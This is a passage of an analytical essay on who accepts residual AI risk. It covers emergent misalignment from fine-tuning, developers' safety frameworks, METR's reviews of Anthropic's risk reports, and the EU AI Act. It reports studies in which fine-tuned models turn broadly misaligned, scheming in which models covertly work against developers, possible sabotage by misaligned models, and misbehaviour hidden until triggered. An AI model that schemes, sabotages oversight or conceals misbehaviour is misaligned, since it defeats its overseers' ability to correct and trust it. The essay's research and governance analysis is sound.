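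Most answers did not show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein report a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, but it is still a lot for a model fine-tuned only on code. The experiment also had good controls, which showed that fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that it did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

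In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for fine-tuners because their reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

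Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. When they trained 12 open models on insecure code, two showed the effect in both training runs and three more showed it in one. The two models that showed it in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size among eight open models, but their largest had 70 billion parameters, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

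The subject of the training data also matters. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible result). The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, though part of that may reflect a general loss of ability. It was only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. These low scores may be a sign of progress, though Domingues and colleagues suggest that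 their training method may have reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed.

The usual short test can also miss the change. When Domingues and colleagues put the eight original questions to models they had trained on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00. Their longer test measured a shift of 0.18 in discrimination in the same models. Even a software firm that knew about emergent misalignment and ran the eight questions could have concluded that its model was fine.

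A fine-tuner that knows to look for misalignment has some remedies. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In 5 of the 7 affected runs with insecure code, stopping training early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. They had no checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they trained it at a much lower learning rate instead, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment. When the training data was medical advice, however, stopping early never avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the learning. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Domingues and colleagues caution, citing other work, that some remedies hide the problem, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it.

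Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is predictable. They measured how close each of 822 questions lay to the training data in the base model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A fine-tuner could use this measurement before training to decide which questions to test. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, which open weights provide and an ordinary interface does not. A firm that fine-tunes an open model can therefore know more about its risk, in this respect, than the firm in the example.

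A developer may not be able to protect its model in advance from the effects of harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose original training data differed, including one trained on extra material about well-behaved AI. That model behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

All these experiments used deliberately bad data, and the software firm used replies from real clinicians. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. So the firm's chatbot probably won't start recommending bank robbery. It may still become more willing to give dangerous medical answers, and several studies of ordinary medical fine-tuning found this:

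- *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared a small Llama model with UltraMedical, a medical version of it. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.6 to 61.2 per cent. Another medical version of the same Llama model reached only 4.8 per cent.
- *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test in Japanese, gave two Qwen3 models safety scores of 5.60 and 6.40. Their medical versions scored 4.50 and 4.85.
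- *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned Qwen3 model did worse than the original on every safety measure.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), however, found that medical fine-tuning made some models less safe and others safer, and that only UltraMedical improved consistently. Two tests thus gave opposite results for models of the same name, so a hospital's decision to accept the risk might depend on which test it had seen. Fine-tuning can also weaken other safeguards, sometimes accidentally and sometimes deliberately.

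Hacker and Holweg treat a customised model's output as the joint product of the developer and the customiser. They want the developer to test the base model with general benchmarks and the customiser to test the adapted model in the context where people will use it. If the base model behaves well under standard conditions, they consider it reasonable to attribute a fault to the customiser.

This division is sensible for most faults but fits emergent misalignment badly. The harm appears in the adapted model, outside its intended context, and neither company tests that combination. Comparing the base and adapted models also does not fully settle who is to blame, because how strongly a model reacts to flawed data depends partly on the base model. The same datasets changed Ministral-3-14B's behavior a lot and Qwen3.8-27B's hardly at all. The developer could measure this sensitivity before release,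 but a small software firm usually could not. The size of the training job is also a poor guide to the risk, since a few thousand examples were enough to cause emergent misalignment in these experiments. Yet under EU guidance, whether a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties depends mainly on computing power.

### A hundred thousand small acceptances

So far there has been one hospital. Suppose instead that 100,000 deployers use products based on the same model, and that each accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year of the same severe event. Each deployer's decision looks reasonable. If the events are independent, the chance that a given deployer avoids the event is 0.999999, and the chance that all of them do is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 100,000 times, which is about 0.905. The chance of at least one event is therefore

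1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If 100,000 deployers each accept an independent one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a harmful event, the chance of at least one such event is about 9.5 per cent a year and 63 per cent over ten years. To keep the yearly total at one in a million, each deployer would have to hold its own chance to about one in 100 billion. A deployer has no reason to set such a limit and usually doesn't know how many others there are. If the event is the death of one patient, society accepts higher chances than 9.5 per cent from many useful technologies, but if it is an epidemic, no developer, fine-tuner or deployer decided that this chance was acceptable.

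The deployers also cannot check the figure. A hospital would need about three million years without an event to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below one in a million a year. All 100,000 deployers could show this in thirty years by pooling their experience, but only if their failures are independent.

Deployers that share a base model often won't fail independently. Suppose 100,000 deployers use a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of coming to light, perhaps because some new kind of question triggers it. When it does, each deployer has a 1 in 100 chance of the severe event. Each deployer's annual risk is therefore 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. If the deployers faced that same risk independently, the expected number of events would be the same, one every ten years on average, but the chance of any event in a given year would be 9.5 per cent.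 With the shared flaw, that chance is about 0.01 per cent, but about 1,000 deployers have the event when the flaw comes to light.

Correlation is better for the public if a single event would already be a catastrophe, because it makes a year with at least one event much rarer, but it is worse if society can cope with single events and not with many at once. For example, a hospital whose system fails can send patients to a neighbouring hospital, unless that hospital uses the same model. The hospital can't tell from its own one-in-a-million figure which situation it is in.

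One advantage of a shared flaw is that everyone else can learn from the first few failures, provided somebody collects the reports and can act on them. A developer that runs the model can notice a pattern across its customers and withdraw the model from all of them the same day. With open weights, there may be no complete list of deployers to warn, and each must decide for itself whether to stop using the model.

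### What each party could competently accept

Judged by its knowledge and control, the hospital could accept the remaining risk of wrong answers if it measures errors on its own patients and keeps the power to switch the chatbot off. It could also accept part of the risk of a data leak, but only for its own systems and the data it chooses to send. Being competent to make these decisions does not settle what the hospital owes the patients who bear the harm.

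The software firm could accept the ordinary defects of its medical fine-tuning, such as a tendency to give outdated advice about a drug. It could competently accept the risk that fine-tuning has changed the model's other safeguards only after testing the fine-tuned model far outside medicine, probably with the developer's help. Without those tests, it would be accepting a risk it had not examined. The developer has the tests but may never have seen the fine-tuned model, so neither company is clearly responsible for this risk unless they agree on who will do the testing.

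The developer is the only party that could make an informed decision about theft of the weights, and it can accept its own commercial loss. It knows the most about misuse for mass harm, and it can decide not to release the model. But almost all of that harm would fall on people outside the company, and knowing the most about the risk does not entitle the developer to accept it for them. The hospital and the software firm have no better claim, since they know and control less.

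Much the same is true of the combined risk from all deployers. A developer that runs its own model can at least estimate that risk and intervene, though it would again be deciding for the public. After an open-weight release, no company can see the combined risk or stop it.

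## How leading developers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable

Each time a developer releases a model, it decides for the public that the remaining risk is acceptable, even if nobody in the company describes the release that way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that in hazardous industries a risk owner either accepts a residual risk or spends more on reducing it. They think AI developers implicitly make the same decision in much of what they do, such as releasing a model or publishing its system card, a report on its abilities and safeguards. For example, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported a training method that cut scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may have accepted the remainder as residual risk.

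A model's release shows that somebody chose to go ahead, but not who chose, what they knew, or whether they compared the risk with any limit. Some of this information is in the developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to proceed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar.

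### Who decides at Anthropic

The current version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It covers only catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Every three to six months the company must publish a Risk Report on four dangers:

- help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
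- help with inventing new ones
- sabotage by misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily
- AI that automates research and so speeds up everything else, including the other dangers.

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

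Anthropic's management can ordinarily accept a risk without anyone else's agreement. The board and the trust find out afterwards. They must approve a Risk Report in advance only if a comparison with rival developers played a major role in the decision to go ahead.

Making the chief executive a risk owner has real advantages. The chief executive can stop a release and has to answer for it to the board, so the same person has both authority and accountability, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require. The officer's position is weaker. The policy does not say what happens if the two disagree, and a member of staff who disagrees with the chief executive is unlikely to win often. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints about breaches of it. As some protection, Anthropic lets employees report a breach to another executive instead, and a board member must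 be among the recipients if the complaint concerns the officer. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic publishes a redacted report. At least 200 employees get the full text, and the rest of the regular staff get a version with minimal redactions. Before July, all regular staff were entitled to the full text. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the material is sensitive and the company has grown.

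Anthropic can release new models before its next report. If it considers a new model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. Other releases rely on the existing assessment. Executives therefore accept risk partly through decisions that cover a family of models and a set of safeguards for several months. This is probably unavoidable for a company that releases models often, but it depends on somebody noticing when a new model no longer resembles the ones in the report.

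### What the risk has to satisfy

The chief executive and the officer have no numerical limit to compare the risk with. For each danger, Anthropic describes a level of capability and a "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make once its models reach that level. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument is that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. But these are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its more modest unconditional promises are to maintain at least its present protections against weapons misuse, pursue a list of safety goals that it can revise, and explain in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

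Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter on paper. Until February 2026, as Williams and Freund recount, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". This implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks that low. Version 3.0 dropped the language. The decision now depends on a judgement about risks and benefits by the people who run the company, who must publish their reasoning.

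The thresholds have changed as well. Anthropic had defined its threshold for automating AI research as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which the company revised in April and again in July.

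Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI systems normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Under the July revision, the threshold would not be crossed if progress would have slowed to a third of its old rate without AI, and AI tools brought it back to the old rate. The tools would have tripled the pace, but progress overall would not have accelerated.

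Anthropic says it moved the threshold because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which it has found difficult to define. That is believable, and the timing in February doesn't prove that it acted to avoid crossing the threshold. Williams and Freund report another of its reasons, which is that reaching a threshold used to trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a motive to deny that it had reached one. The new policy weakens that motive by making less depend on the threshold, but this also makes the threshold less useful to outsiders. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This offers more protection than ISO 31000, but the people who apply the criteria also draft them.

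### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 separated the roles more clearly. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommended which safeguards a model needed. The chief executive, or someone he designated, made the final decision, which expressly included accepting any residual risk. A committee of the board oversaw these decisions. The arrangement was much like Anthropic's, except that OpenAI's board had explicit power to reverse a decision.

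Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 relied on internal governance bodies rather than one named executive. Once a model reached a listed dangerous capability, the company would release it only after such a body had found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. xAI's framework of August 2025 used the term "risk owner" for staff whom the company intended to put in charge of reducing particular dangers. This covers only part of a risk owner's role, because it leaves out deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

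Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI developers use safety cases properly. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests at the end are one part of the argument that it is safe. Safety cases for AI tend to consist of tests in which the developer looked for dangerous behaviour in a finished model and did not find it. This is weaker evidence for an executive who has to accept the risk, because it depends on how well the testers searched.

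The frameworks also differ in what happens when a model reaches a threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta's thresholds led to outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development", with little detail about safeguards, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI used theirs to decide which safeguards a model needs. If two companies found the same dangerous ability, one might therefore cancel the release while the other added a filter and went ahead. Either decision could be right, but an outsider can't conclude that two models are about equally safe just because both met their developers' criteria.

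A more basic problem is that these thresholds measure what a model can do, which is only a proxy for how likely it is to cause harm. The same ability is more dangerous if many people want to misuse it or the safeguards are easy to get around. In American aviation, by contrast, the criterion for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, which an engineer can compare directly with an estimated failure rate. Ziosi and colleagues add that AI developers often leave out a safety margin for errors in testing and for later improvements to the model, though the EU's code of practice calls for one.

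The frameworks offer the least guidance on total risk. Suppose a company judges four independent dangers separately, finds that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and accepts each because its limit is 2 in 1,000. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 4 in 1,000, which is twice the limit for each danger and which nobody has accepted. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly have them decide on each risk separately, and that rules for combining the results are often missing or only implied. Anthropic's current policy requires an overall assessment but gives no method for producing one.

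Risks can't always be added together, because there is no common unit for harms as different as a leaked medical record and an epidemic. Some established industries let a company offset an increase in one risk with an equal or greater reduction in another. This works reasonably well if the same people face both risks. But a developer that accepted more danger from weapons because it had reduced fraud would be trading one group's safety for another's.

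### When a rival's conduct changes the answer

Anthropic gave up its implied pause mainly because of competition. It argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore allows a marginal risk analysis, an estimate of how much danger the company's own models add to the danger that other developers' models unavoidably pose.

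The idea predates 2026. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version of the policy, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The earlier commitments were therefore always conditional, but the condition was in a footnote and many readers took the commitments to be firm. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

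Under version 3.4, if Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on a marginal analysis, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve. Questions of interpretation, presumably including whether the role was major, go to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

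A rival's conduct can also make the policy stricter. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match them, again delaying if necessary. These commitments are serious, but neither would apply if three companies were within a few months of each other and one of them was careless, which is when outsiders would most want somebody to stop.

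The strength of the marginal argument depends on the danger. A criminal who can already get the same help from another company's model gains little from a second source, so withholding it would protect few people. But the risk of sabotage by a misaligned model adds to the risk from other companies' models, so a rival's recklessness doesn't excuse a company for adding its own risk. If each of two companies runs a model with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the second company roughly doubles the total risk.

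Even for misuse, the baseline for comparison can drift upward. Suppose that every developer accepts a model up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one available. No single step looks large, but after ten steps the risk could be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic. They also found that developers use different baselines, with some comparing a new model with human performance and others with their own last model or a competitor's. Moonshot makes a similar comparison when it aims not to go beyond what freely available models can do.

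Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and it might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies deployment will not have that effect. But they already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old clause also gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, whether or not it was.

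Williams and Freund are right about the honesty, but that does not mean Anthropic should judge the comparison. A marginal analysis requires knowing about rivals' unreleased models and safeguards, which Anthropic mostly doesn't, and it gives the company a commercial interest in the answer. Williams and Freund also point out that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

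### Models used only inside the company

Some of the most capable models have no outside users, at least for a while. Developers use them to write code, run experiments and help train their successors. No customer, such as a hospital or software firm, takes part in deciding whether the risk is acceptable, so the developer fairly closely matches the standards' description of an organisation managing its own affairs. It knows the system, can change it, and can switch it off. But someone could still steal the model, and a misaligned model could sabotage the training of later models or the evidence about their safety. In either case, outsiders might bear most of the harm.

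Developers disclose little about how they make these decisions. Ziosi and colleagues report that transparency about public releases has improved in recent years, but that far less is known about internal use. They cite researchers who suspect that developers' governance of internal use may be largely absent. Customers, journalists and independent testers can find faults in a public model, but the developer's own staff have to find those in an internal one.

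Anthropic's policy does cover internal models. A Risk Report must include any model that the company finds could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already reported on. At a minimum, this includes every model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days, counted from its own finding. The next report must also consider whether past decisions to use such models internally still appear reasonable. The public may therefore learn about an internal model only after it has been in use for weeks or months.

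Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the review conducted before a model is deployed internally. The report also covers a model it calls only Model 2, which Anthropic was using internally in mid-July and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the strongest of its other models. Readers could learn something about the risks of a system they could not otherwise examine.

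The other frameworks differed in how far they covered development and internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" level of capability, but required them during development only at "Critical". In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment depended on the four companies' willingness to take part.

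In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not get much help from its models in causing a catastrophe. The recommended controls would restrict employees "up to and including the company's CEO", who at Anthropic is one of the two people who accept the risk.

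### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that the company has found to cross the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and the company asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have usually made their decision, which reviewers can criticise in public but can't block.

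METR has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

The August report was less reassuring than its predecessor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on ai.rud.is, describes how Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also worsened its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Because nobody had noticed the gap earlier, the executives had accepted a risk on the assumption that a safeguard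 was working better than it was. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since it could probably have kept it quiet.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well.

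A model that is too weak to carry out serious sabotage is safe whatever its inclinations are, but Anthropic can accept the risk on that basis only until it builds a stronger one. Anthropic began its case for low risk by claiming that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it listed as a limitation that they might be stronger than it believed.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose an executive is 80 per cent sure that the risk is low before she reads an assessment. If the assessment would produce a finding of "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, and 60 per cent of the time when it is high, that finding should raise her confidence only to (0.80 × 0.95) /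 (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60), or about 86 per cent. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

About two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much better access, including extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself determines when its models have crossed the automated research threshold. That determination also helps trigger the mandatory external review, so if the company wrongly concludes that its models have not crossed the threshold, the review that might correct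 the error may never start.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. In response to Anthropic's comments, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology, but they did not change their conclusions. Still, the publication terms were more restrictive than those the policy describes for a full external review, which would let reviewers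 publish anything that isn't confidential.

METR's published criticisms suggest that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic does, though a reviewer with no ties to the company might have been harsher. METR's lack of authority seems a more serious problem. It found the evidence inadequate in two of its three reviews, but the policy did not require Anthropic to withdraw or restrict a model as a result.

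### Who controls the deciders

If the chief executive accepts too much risk, someone needs the power to replace him. Anthropic, which applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq, divides that power in an unusual way. According to its filing for the share sale, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, and a company formed by the seven co-founders holds a different one. The co-founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share has any economic rights.

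The public's shares carry the other 49.9 per cent of the votes, so they can't outvote the founders if the founders are united. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, which implies that the seven together own roughly a tenth of it. They could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep the controlling vote. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use it, the votes of the founders' share are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have been left in the founders' company for 90 days.

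This protects the people who accept the risk from investors who might want faster or slower releases. Dario Amodei is a co-founder and a director as well as the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board. So one of the two people who decide on residual risk also shares control of the founders' vote.

The trust is the main counterweight. It can't reverse a particular release under the safety policy, but it can replace most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. This power is most useful as a threat, and using it is slow compared with a launch. The founders and employees together may also be able to overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees have their own class of shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

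Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz calls this group a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Their expertise may be enough for choosing directors, but it would be less adequate for deciding whether a marginal risk analysis is sound, the one risk decision that the policy reserves for the trust and the board.

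Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This partly answers the objection that a company's objectives may not include outsiders' interests. The directors must now weigh the interests of the hospital's patients, but the patients have no part in choosing the directors or the trustees.

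### Why developers keep the decision

The developers' best reason for deciding themselves is that they have the test results, the training records and the staff who understand them. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be right for future models. An outside authority with a fixed list might demand the wrong ones. Another reason is secrecy, because a full safety assessment can contain trade secrets and details of safeguards that would help an attacker. Anthropic adds that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of such reports, so it treats its own reviews as an experiment.

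Commercial pressure also influences these decisions. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that without this it would lose to its rivals. A company that believes this will be reluctant to let anyone else decide when it must wait.

These are good reasons for having developers prepare the evidence, and perhaps for letting them act quickly when something goes wrong. They are weaker reasons for letting developers decide how much danger other people must live with, just as an oil company's knowledge of its wells did not entitle it to decide how much risk a fishing town should bear. Developers could also partly remedy the lack of reviewers. Williams and Freund suggest that a commitment to work with reviewing organisations would help to create them, and that requiring board approval for models above a certain capability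 would add little burden.

Anthropic states in its policy that the best way to carry out the policy's recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide which must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgement about the company's own models.

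## How EU law allocates the decision

In the European Union, a public authority can now overrule a developer that has decided its own model is safe enough. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. A high-risk system is a product for a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants, or one whose failure could endanger people, such as some medical devices. The most capable models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning dangers specific to their abilities that could spread widely through the products built on them. Both sets of rules place most duties on the "provider", roughly the company that develops the system or model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

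### High-risk systems

*Article 9* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a risk management process throughout the life of a high-risk system. The provider must identify dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable".

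The clause does not specify who makes the judgement. The provider has to make it first, because the provider is responsible under the Act for complying with Article 9. For some products, an outside certifier (a "notified body" under the Act) then checks whether the system meets the requirements, and it could refuse a certificate if the provider's reasoning was poor. Deployers and affected outsiders have no part in the judgement.

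The Act also does not define "acceptable". It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and to add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. Technical feasibility does not depend on cost, so on a literal reading a provider might have to adopt any safeguard that works, although another paragraph calls for an "appropriate balance". During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to require the judgement to be reasonable, but the final clause omits that condition. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* suggests interpreting acceptable residual risk through the principles of precaution, proportionality and ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable).

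ALARP would at least give the provider a test to apply. Article 9 is about harm to people's health, safety and rights, so the provider would have to weigh a safeguard's cost against that harm, not just against its own losses.

Article 9 is stricter than ISO 31000 about timing, because providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. But it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a serious risk cannot reasonably be reduced in these ways, the article on its face does not require anyone to judge whether it is acceptable.

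The Commission's 2021 draft would have required providers to tell deployers (then called "users") about the residual risks. The final text instead requires providers to supply the information listed in Article 13, and training where appropriate. That information includes the system's accuracy, its limitations, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to harm. If a hospital's chatbot makes more mistakes about children's doses, the hospital should therefore find out. But the software firm doesn't have to explain why it considers the error rate acceptable, so the hospital has to make its own decision without that reasoning.

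These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the hospital's chatbot is a medical device that needs outside certification, the software firm has until August 2028 to comply. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

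### When a customer becomes the provider

Under *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, the duty to judge the residual risk can move to another company. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that isn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a hospital bought a general writing assistant and used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it would become the provider, because emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The hospital would then have to carry out the whole Article 9 process itself.

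This puts the duty on the party that chose the dangerous use, which seems fair, but the original provider still has most of the knowledge. The Omnibus is meant to correct this by requiring the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The maker of the writing assistant would probably do so, and the hospital would then have to judge a system it could not examine.

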